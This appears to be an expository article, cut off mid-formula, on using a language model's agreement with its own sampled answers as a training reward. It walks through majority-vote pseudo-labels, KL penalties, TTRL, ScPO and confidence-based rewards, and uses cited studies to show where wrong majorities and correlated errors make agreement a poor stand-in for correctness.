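# Self-consistency as a training signal: when a model's agreement with itself is mistaken for correctness

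## What self-consistency is and how it became a training signal

Self-consistency in a language model is agreement among several answers or judgements that the model gives to the same question or to related ones. Researchers first used it to choose an answer, by sampling many and keeping the most common. They then began to train models on it, using agreement in place of an answer key. Most of the problems with this kind of training arise because the answer a model tends to repeat can be wrong.

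Suppose a language model is asked what three adults and one child pay for cinema tickets if an adult ticket costs £12 and children pay half. It answers eight times, and its answers differ because it draws each word partly at random. Five of the answers are 42, two are 40, and one is 36, which leaves out the child. Someone who needs a single answer can take the most common one, 42, which is correct here. Doing so doesn't change the model, which will still be wrong about three times in eight if asked again.

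The same vote can be used to train the model. A program gives each of the five answers of 42 a score of 1 and each of the other three a score of 0. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make answers like those five more probable. After enough rounds, nearly every answer is 42, so the vote is no longer needed.

Suppose the question also says that under-fives pay £4 and that the child is four, so the right answer becomes 40. If the model usually overlooks this new sentence and gives the same eight answers as before, the scores stay the same too. The five wrong answers earn 1, the two right answers earn 0, and training makes the model overlook the sentence every time. The five wrong answers form a *wrong majority*, which the procedure cannot detect because it never checks answers against the price list.

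### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring answers that the model generates. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. It therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers to any question, and the literature calls the model, viewed this way, the *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete answer, including its reasoning, sampled from the policy during training. The *reward* is the rollout's numerical score. Training alternates between sampling a group of rollouts and changing the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

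For mathematics and code, developers usually base the reward on an *external check*, in which a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. An *internal reward* uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. The scoring rule in the cinema example is an internal reward called the *majority-vote reward*. It gives 1 to a rollout whose final answer is the most common one in its group, and 0 otherwise. The most common answer serves as a *pseudo-label*, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as if it were known to be correct.

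Developers often add a charge for change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. With this *KL penalty*, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model from before training and β sets the price. In the cinema example the reference model puts 5/8 of its probability on 42, 2/8 on 40 and 1/8 on 36. Moving everything onto 42 produces a divergence of ln(8/5), about 0.47. Moving everything onto 40 produces 1.39, and onto 36, 2.08. The penalty is lowest for the answer that the model already preferred, whether or not that answer is true. It can also be very small. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set β to 0.001. At that price, turning a five-eighths majority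 into certainty costs less than a thousandth of a point and gains 0.375 in average reward. (Real runs compute the divergence over tokens, so these figures only give a sense of proportion.)

### Agreement, correctness and calibration

Repeated judgements can agree with one another without being correct. People who design psychological tests have long distinguished agreement, which they call *reliability*, from correctness, which they call *validity*. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time the same person steps on it, but the reading is wrong. Averaging many readings removes random scatter but leaves the two-kilo error, and voting likewise leaves any error that the judgements share.

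*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a test of commercial models on eye charts where every symbol points the same way, so a consistent reader should give one direction for the whole chart. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, gave a single direction on 96% of trials but was accurate on only 43.0%. Screening for internal consistency alone would have passed this combination of model and setting, which was the least accurate in the study. Economists face the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for something that nobody sells. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the economists' tests to language models and concludes that a model that passes has shown that "its answers are coherent, not that they are right".

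A model's agreement with itself can be evidence that it is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on which judgements agree. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), each model's ratings were highly consistent across the items of a questionnaire, with a median score of 0.91 out of a possible 1. Across raters, though, this internal consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well the ratings identified patients who reported depression. A model can form one overall impression and rate every item to match it. Agreement between independent repeated runs did track validity, with a correlation of 0.76, as did agreement across rewordings, at 0.71.

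*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If vote share is read as confidence, a calibrated model's majority answer is right about five-eighths of the time on questions where five-eighths of its answers agree. Measuring this takes many questions, so the cinema question alone is not enough.

Training can move the three properties in different directions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, splits its votes 60 to 40 on every one, and has the right majority answer on 600. The majority's 60% vote share matches its 60% accuracy, so the model is calibrated. A single answer drawn from the model is right 52% of the time, because it is right 60% of the time on the 600 questions and 40% of the time on the other 400. If training then makes every vote unanimous without changing the leading answer on any question, single answers are right 60% of the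 time, up from 52%. But agreement rises to 100% on every question, including the 400 the model gets wrong, so its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 40 points.

### From pseudo-labels to votes

Training a model on its own guesses is much older than large language models. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count the method among the earliest in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. A classifier first learns from the labelled examples. It then labels some of the others, and a new classifier trains on both sets. If the first classifier labelled everything at once, the new one would perform just as it did, so implementers accept only predictions above some threshold of confidence. A low threshold admits more errors, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased because the classifier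 learned it from a small sample.

Researchers in language processing used self-training for parsing and machine translation, though *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (2009) noted that it had little theoretical support. The same paper describes a related method, co-training, which already used agreement to select training examples. Two models learn separately, often from different features of the data, and the examples on which they agree become labelled examples for the next round. Designers of co-training methods typically assume that the two models are independent. But eight answers from one language model come from the same parameters, so a flaw in those parameters can affect all eight.

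*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) gave an early warning from image classification. A network that trains on its own mistakes grows more confident in them and comes to resist correction, a problem known in the field as *confirmation bias*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error rate of 11.40%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which keeps the network from becoming too confident, cut that to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, blending was not enough, and the error rate was 32.10%. In that setting, a training batch of 100 images contained on average only one with a true label, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of truly labelled images per batch. The voting-based methods that researchers later developed for language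 models generally have no equivalent of these labelled images.

The term "self-consistency" was introduced for a method of choosing answers that involves no training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to reason step by step, sampled 40 solutions per question and chose the most common final answer. They hypothesized that different correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of solutions that agreed with the most common answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggested that low agreement could warn of an unreliable answer. They also noticed that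 solutions can agree on a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it contains errors. In one example, two sampled solutions correctly deny that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but one of them uses slightly incorrect population figures. One of their ideas for future work was to fine-tune a model on answers it had chosen by vote.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) used self-consistency to train a model in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They gave PaLM training questions without the answers and sampled 32 solutions to each. They then took the most common answer, which they described as "not necessarily a correct answer", and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it. Afterwards, a single solution was right on 73.5% of the GSM8K test questions. This was almost exactly the accuracy the original model had achieved by voting, so training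 had given single solutions most of the benefit of the vote. Voting with the fine-tuned model raised accuracy to 82.1%. They also found that voting with this model worked best at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and took this as a sign that training had narrowed its range of answers.

They argued that the wrong pseudo-labels were tolerable because the vote share was well calibrated. On the GSM8K training questions, it was a good guide to accuracy, and wrong majorities tended to have fewer solutions behind them and so contributed fewer training examples. Wang and colleagues judged the same model poorly calibrated, but they were looking at the probability it assigned to each individual solution, which was nearly the same for good and bad solutions. How often an answer came up was a better guide to whether it was correct, at least on these fairly easy problems and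 before any training on votes had begun.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned the vote into a reward in *TTRL*. They applied reinforcement learning to a benchmark's questions without its answers, sampling 64 solutions per question for the vote and training on 32 of them. Huang and colleagues had fixed their pseudo-labels once, before fine-tuning. In *TTRL* the current model keeps voting during training, so the labels can improve or deteriorate as the model changes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition. Zuo and colleagues also found that trained models could outdo the majority vote of the model they had started from, which might have seemed an upper limit. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same Qwen model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

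Shafayat and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and compared it with training on the true answers. On two of three collections of mathematics problems, it matched the peak accuracy that training on the true answers reached on separate test problems. On the third, accuracy began to fall after roughly 400 to 600 steps, the start of what later researchers call *collapse*. Other groups dropped the vote and rewarded the model's confidence directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace those rewards to the same classification research that produced pseudo-labels, so the 2019 warning applies to all these methods.

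### Why developers want to train without labels

The most obvious reason is cost. Somebody has to write each question, solve it and check the solution, and a stronger model needs harder questions, which fewer people can write and which take longer. An automatic checker removes the need to grade each answer by hand, but somebody has to design it. By contrast, counting votes adds almost no computation because, as Shafayat and colleagues point out, this kind of reinforcement learning typically samples 16 to 64 solutions per question anyway.

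The other reason applies to models near or above the level of human experts. According to He and colleagues, reliable answers become steadily harder to obtain as models reach that level in specialised fields. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that solutions also grow longer, and that the people who assess them may need a model's help to find the errors. If nobody can supply the answers, a developer who wants to continue needs another signal, and the model's own judgement is always available.

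Majority voting needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but works poorly for essays or open-ended advice. The method is therefore easiest to use where answer keys are also easiest to make. The experiments that made it well known used competition and textbook problems whose answers the researchers already had. They withheld the answers during training, then used them to measure accuracy. A developer working on problems beyond the reach of experts would have no such answers, and would see agreement rise without learning whether accuracy had risen too. That developer would need to know in advance when to trust a majority, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle to designing such methods in a principled way.

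## When agreement is evidence of correctness

Wang and colleagues gave the usual reason for trusting a majority, which is that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer while mistaken ones scatter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer doesn't need half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong answers. Each wrong answer comes up about 10% of the time, so a vote over enough samples will choose the right one. If 40 of those 70 percentage points instead fall on one wrong answer, the vote will choose that answer, even though the model is right as often as before.

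The argument therefore requires that the model reach the right answer reasonably often and that no single wrong answer come up even more often. Methods that train on votes rely on both conditions, although Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dual Consensus* that the correct solutions may be in the minority.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the second premise by measuring how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n of the samples are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers match is

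Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

In the cinema question with the special price for under-fives, six of the eight answers are wrong. Five of the wrong answers are 42 and one is 36, so the chance that two of them picked at random match is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or about 67%.

Althoubi took eight samples per question from two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without written-out reasoning using the same parameters. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no answer options, two wrong answers to the same question from the smaller model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. On GPQA, where an even scatter over the three wrong options would give 33%, the figures were 65% and 77%. Matches were more common with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five sets of questions. So mistakes scatter less than the argument assumes,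 and least when the model reasons. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer, and the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects on voting roughly cancelled out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical version of the argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: every voter chooses one of two options, all voters have the same probability, above one half, of being right, and they vote independently. For an odd number of voters, the probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) adds that, if both options are equally likely to be correct before the vote, no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors.

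Adding independent voters makes the majority more accurate only if each voter is right more than half the time. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If each is right with probability 0.4, those figures fall to 32% and about 2%.

The size of the majority matters too. If each voter is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

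1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their vote is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8 to 6. Only the size of the lead matters, so an 8–6 majority is no more reliable than a 2–0 majority. This is the formal reason for treating a large vote share as high confidence, but it holds only if each adviser is right more than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority with a two-vote lead is right 31% of the time, and one with a ten-vote lead is right less than 2% of the time.

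Philosophers have studied the same problem through the testimony of witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story highly probable. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each of two witnesses names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If both name the same person, the probability that this person is guilty is 62%, although each witness alone is usually wrong. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 30%. If both are guessing at random, it stays at 10%. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), analyzed such cases with probability theory. As Olsson explains in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of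 Philosophy*'s entry on coherentism, agreement supports a claim only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and each has some credibility alone.

### Many samples from one model

The eight answers to the cinema question are independent in one sense, because the model produces each without seeing the others. They are like eight rolls of the same loaded die. Sampling more answers would show more reliably which answer the model tends to give, but not whether that answer is right.

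Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how well this picture fits wrong majorities. For each question, they used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the result with a run they had held back. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition, so a fixed preference for one wrong answer was enough to explain it. For GPT-4.1, the simulation accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59–78% on AIME. But the GPT-4.1 data came from many people who each wrote their own prompts, so the unexplained agreement may come from how the data were collected rather than from the model.

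The votes stop being independent once there is more than one question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard, and is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the hard ones. Its average accuracy is 60%, like that of the five voters above. But a majority vote of five answers is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 16% of the time on the hard ones, which averages 58%. That is ten points below the jury theorem's figure for independent voters and two points below the accuracy of a single answer. With more votes, the average approaches 50%, because the majority becomes right on every easy question and wrong on every hard one.

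*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives a similar example, in which chance first sets how strongly all the voters lean towards the better candidate. Each voter can then be right 60% of the time while the majority's chance of being right never reaches 62.5%, however many people vote. The original theorem guarantees nothing when votes are dependent, but dependence doesn't always make the majority unreliable. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a version of the theorem that Ladha proved for dependent jurors in 1992.

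A standard formula measures how much the dependence costs. Let r be the correlation, across questions, between one vote being right and another being right. It is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. As *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives, the number of right votes among n has a variance of np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r), where independent votes would give np(1 − p). The share of right votes therefore varies as much as it would with only

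n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. For 32 votes with a correlation of 0.5, this *effective number of votes* is 1.9. A thousand votes would not bring it above 2, because the limit is 1/r.

In the example with easy and hard questions, the correlation is 0.375, so five votes count as two independent ones. This effective number measures how much of the sampling is repetition, but not whether voting helps or harms. The same paper approximates accuracy from the effective number. If the average voter is right more than half the time, the predicted accuracy rises with the effective number. For the easy and hard questions, it rises towards 63% as votes are added, while the true accuracy falls towards 50%.

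### How often large majorities are right

On fairly easy questions with short answers, vote share is a good guide to correctness. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found this on primary-school word problems. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) also treats the link between vote share and accuracy as a main advantage of voting, and its short-answer tests use MATH problems and TriviaQA trivia questions.

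Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs submitted by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, the rank correlation between the majority answer's vote share and its correctness ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA cases, and 48% of those majorities were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement and slightly higher accuracy. The participants' model versions were not recorded, but when Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, the larger model again had higher agreement but not higher accuracy.

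Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, took 64 samples from each of two small models on all 198 questions of GPQA's hardest subset. The table shows how often, in the two studies, a GPQA answer was wrong when a large majority of samples agreed on it. Ding's Claude results are exploratory and cover only 48 questions.

| Model | Study | Samples per question | Size of majority | Majorities that were wrong |
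|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | Ding | 50 | 80% or more | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ding | 50 | 80% or more | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Ding | 10 | 80% or more | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding | 10 | 80% or more | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bahuguna | 64 | 75% or more | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bahuguna | 64 | 75% or more | 71% |

For the two small models, accuracy did not rise steadily with agreement. Qwen's majorities were right 34% of the time when they held between a quarter and half of the votes, 28% between half and three-quarters, and 53% above that. Llama's were right about 30% of the time regardless of the majority's size, but Llama was barely better than chance on these questions.

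Bahuguna also found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These figures mostly reflect how often the vote was wrong, because when the majority answer is wrong, single samples are sometimes right and the vote almost never is. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the total gains from voting were larger than the total losses. For Qwen, voting lowered the chance of a right answer most often in chemistry (66.7% of questions), followed by physics (50.0%) and biology (36.8%), though there were only 19 biology questions.

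Question format also matters. GPQA offers four options, with wrong ones designed to be plausible, so a model's mistakes easily cluster on one of them. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 mini's average agreement was about 80% on GPQA and between 46% and 61% on AIME, and agreement correlated more strongly with correctness on AIME (0.52 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.26 to 0.38).

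More capable models make fewer mistakes overall, but no fewer of the kind that voting across samples can't catch. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters and counted the errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. On science and trivia questions, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as the models grew, while errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer.

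Newer models show a similar pattern on questions they usually get right. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had at least 80% agreement across rewordings of the question. Those errors were only about 6% of all answers, so answers with that much agreement were still usually right. But discarding every answer below 80% agreement would have removed only 40% of the errors.

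### Whether different models make different mistakes

Agreement between two models would be stronger evidence of correctness than one model's agreement with itself if the two made unrelated mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% in the first collection and 42% in the second, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and designs.

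Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken agreement as evidence. Nine models from seven companies judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine votes worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Choosing models from different companies gave little protection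 against shared errors, as the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each came from two different companies.

Flawed test questions cause some of these shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found one on which all 37 chose the same wrong option, and six more on which 36 did. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. Ambiguous or mislabelled questions also account for a minority of the confident errors in Ding's data. The true correlation between models' errors is therefore probably somewhat lower than measured, but flawed questions are unlikely to explain a match rate of 60% over thousands of questions.

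Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they describe repeated errors as mostly peculiar to one model. Of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made the same mistake every time, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also made that mistake every time on only 9.6%. But the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also included those that the Llama model got right, or got wrong in varying ways, and their questions had no short list of options to make matching errors more likely. Both results can hold: a second model often avoids the first one's mistake, but when it is wrong too, it tends to be wrong in the same way. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fits this account. It found that agreement across models identified right answers better than one model's own votes on all seven benchmarks,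 by between half a point and 20 points, though shared errors limited how well this worked.

### Checks that need no answer key

Agreement among one model's sampled answers is good evidence of correctness when the model's most common answer is usually right on that kind of question. More sampling can't establish this, because the votes look the same whether that answer is right or wrong. The other conditions are easier to check, and some can be checked without labels.

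A developer can tell from the votes whether there are enough samples to identify the model's most likely answer. If one answer leads by a wide margin, more samples will rarely change the result. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the votes settle, and it needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with no increase in errors. The developer can also see how vote shares vary across questions. If most questions get a large majority, vote share is less able to distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. On GPQA, GPT-4.1's agreement averaged 89%, and the correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was only 0.20. The format of a question shows whether many different wrong answers are possible, but only labels can show whether the model's wrong answers vary.

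Agreement should also hold under changes that don't affect which answer is correct. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 GPQA questions, the majority chose the same content under every ordering for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Part of the original agreement was therefore on a position in the list, which a developer could have discovered without knowing any of the right answers. Passing such a test proves much less than failing it, since 78% of the high-agreement errors in the financial study that Bahuguna cites were identical in every rewording.

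Independence between models is harder to check. Two models that often agree may both be right or may share their mistakes, and the correlation in the effective-votes formula can't be calculated without knowing which answers are wrong. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to estimate the correlation. Kohli's estimate stabilised after about 200. The same sample would show how often large majorities are right, if the unlabelled questions are no harder than the labelled ones and the model stays the same. Training on votes breaks the second condition because it changes the model to increase its agreement with itself.

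## How votes become rewards, and what they do to a single question

In each step of majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times, a program counts the answers, and an update makes the most common one a little more probable. If training continues on a single question, the model usually ends up giving one answer nearly every time. That answer depends mostly on how probable each answer was at the start, and partly on chance.

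### One training step

Zuo and colleagues called their method TTRL, for test-time reinforcement learning, and Shafayat and colleagues called theirs Self-Rewarded Training. Both repeat the same step:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to each question in a small batch.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The program finds the most common answer to each question.
4. Each solution gets its majority-vote reward of 1 or 0.
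5. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the model, and the updated model writes the solutions for the next step.

In Self-Rewarded Training, a batch has 16 questions with 32 solutions each. The program leaves solutions without a readable final answer out of the vote, and drops a question for that step if none of its solutions has one.

The update depends on each solution's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. In the cinema example, five of the eight answers are 42, two are 40 and one is 36, so the average reward is 5/8, or 0.625. Each answer of 42 has an advantage of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and each of the others has 0 − 0.625 = −0.625. The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

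Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out what this does to the answers in a simple case, where each answer has its own adjustable score, or *logit*. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. One step then changes the logit of an answer by

step size × share of the votes × (reward − average reward).

Leaving aside the step size, the logit of 42 rises by 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, while that of 40 falls by 0.156 and that of 36 by 0.078. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of 42 goes from 62.5% to 63.4%. The logit of 40 falls twice as far as that of 36 because 40 came up twice as often. If the child is four and 40 is the right price, the logit of the right answer falls more than that of 36, the less common mistake.

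When all the solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer contributes to the update. When nearly all agree, the size of the advantages depends on the algorithm. Zuo and colleagues use GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 31 of 32 solutions agree, the remaining one has an advantage of −0.97 before the division and −5.6 after it. The update then strongly discourages that solution, even if it is the only correct one. Shafayat and colleagues use RLOO, which compares each solution with the average of the others in its group. In a group of eight, this makes every advantage only 8/7 as large as it would be if the average included the solution itself. However, when Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 with GRPO and two other algorithms, the accuracy curves nearly coincided.

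*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the majority-vote reward for reducing the distribution of answers to a single pseudo-label. Eight answers that split 4–3–1 produce the same rewards as eight that split 4–1–1–1–1, although the 4–3–1 vote was nearly a tie. The average reward still reflects the size of the majority, but the update does not reflect how close the runner-up came.

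### Pairs of frequent and rare answers

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, use votes to build pairs of solutions. Their method, ScPO, samples eight solutions per mathematics question. It chooses one that ends in the most common answer, rejects one that ends in the least common answer, and trains the model to favour the chosen solution over the rejected one. It skips questions on which the leading answer has too few votes, at first fewer than half, and gives each remaining pair the weight

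w = (votes for the chosen answer − votes for the rejected answer) / number of solutions.

For the cinema question, ScPO would choose a solution that ends in 42 and reject the one that ends in 36, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. It would ignore the two solutions that end in 40, so if 40 is the right price, the pair would favor one wrong answer over another.

The main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

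−w ln σ(β ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the policy makes the chosen solution more probable than the reference model did, or the rejected one less probable. An additional term, with the same weight, directly raises the probability of the chosen solution. Training proceeds in rounds, and after each round the new model both writes the next solutions and becomes the new reference model.

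Prasad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for two rounds on unlabelled training questions and extra questions that a model wrote. The table gives its percentage accuracy on test questions. A single answer is the one the model gives under *greedy decoding*, when it always takes the most probable next token.

| Training | GSM8K, single answer | GSM8K, vote of eight | MATH, single answer | MATH, vote of eight |
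|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 51.8 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| ScPO, one round | 61.0 | 71.5 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| ScPO, two rounds | 63.9 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 24.6 |
| Pairs built from known answers, two rounds | 64.3 | 72.6 | 20.3 | 26.9 |

On single answers, ScPO came within a point of training on known answers. It also did better than fine-tuning on majority solutions, a method Huang, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2022, which reached 56.7% on GSM8K after two rounds. In ScPO's second round, single answers became more accurate, but voting became slightly less accurate. The leading answer's share of the vote had grown with each round, so voting offered less improvement over a single answer. Growing agreement also made rejected solutions hard to find, and Prasad and colleagues had to sample eight more solutions at a higher temperature to get some that differed.

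They also trained a Llama model on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, without using the solutions. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% of a Llama model almost nine times its size. Nearly all the improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard ones it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

The threshold for skipping questions affects the trained model's accuracy. On MATH, accepting any leading answer with at least a tenth of the votes gave 6,700 pairs. The chosen answer was right 18 percentage points more often than the rejected one, and the trained model reached 15.4% accuracy. Requiring half the votes left 1,800 pairs, but the difference grew to 57 points and accuracy rose to 17.4%. Requiring 70% left fewer than 700 pairs, and accuracy fell to 14.8%. Prasad and colleagues chose the threshold, and which saved version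 of the model to keep, by measuring accuracy on a separate set of labelled problems, so a developer without labels would have to guess both.

### Rewards for confidence

A model's probabilities, unlike votes, are available for any text, so several groups have used them as rewards instead. He et al. collected the formulas. In the table, T is the number of tokens in a solution, p_t is the model's distribution over possible tokens at position t, and y_t is the token it wrote there.

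| Reward | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low token entropy | −(1/T) Σ entropy(p_t) | How concentrated the next-token probabilities were, on average |
| Average log-probability (also called trajectory-level entropy) | (1/T) Σ ln p_t(y_t) | How probable the tokens that the model wrote were, on average |
| Sequence probability | p_1(y_1) × … × p_T(y_T) | How probable the whole solution was |
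| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(uniform ‖ p_t) | How far the next-token probabilities were from treating all tokens equally |
| Probability gap | Average lead of the most probable token over the next, within the final answer | How clearly the model favoured the answer's tokens |
| Answer share | Solutions with the same answer / all solutions | How many of the model's other solutions agree |

Answer share rewards each answer by the fraction of samples that gave it. In the cinema example, each answer of 42 gets 0.625, each answer of 40 gets 0.25 and the answer of 36 gets 0.125, whereas the majority-vote reward gives them 1, 0 and 0.

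The confidence rewards can score the same text differently. Suppose the model has only two possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 whichever token it writes, so a reward for low entropy is the same for both. A log-probability reward is higher for the likely token (−0.11) than for the unlikely one (−2.30). Self-certainty, like entropy, depends only on the distribution, but it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it can rise a great deal when very unlikely tokens become even less likely.

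Length also affects a reward for sequence probability. A solution of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, is about 4,000 times more probable than a solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Yet the longer solution has the higher average log-probability, because the model was more confident at every step. A model can therefore increase this reward by writing less, whether or not its answers improve.

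### Why the majority's odds grow

He and colleagues analyse the majority-vote reward together with a KL penalty of weight β. They ask which policy would maximise the average reward minus this penalty if training continued on the same rewards until nothing more could be gained. The answer is a standard result:

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

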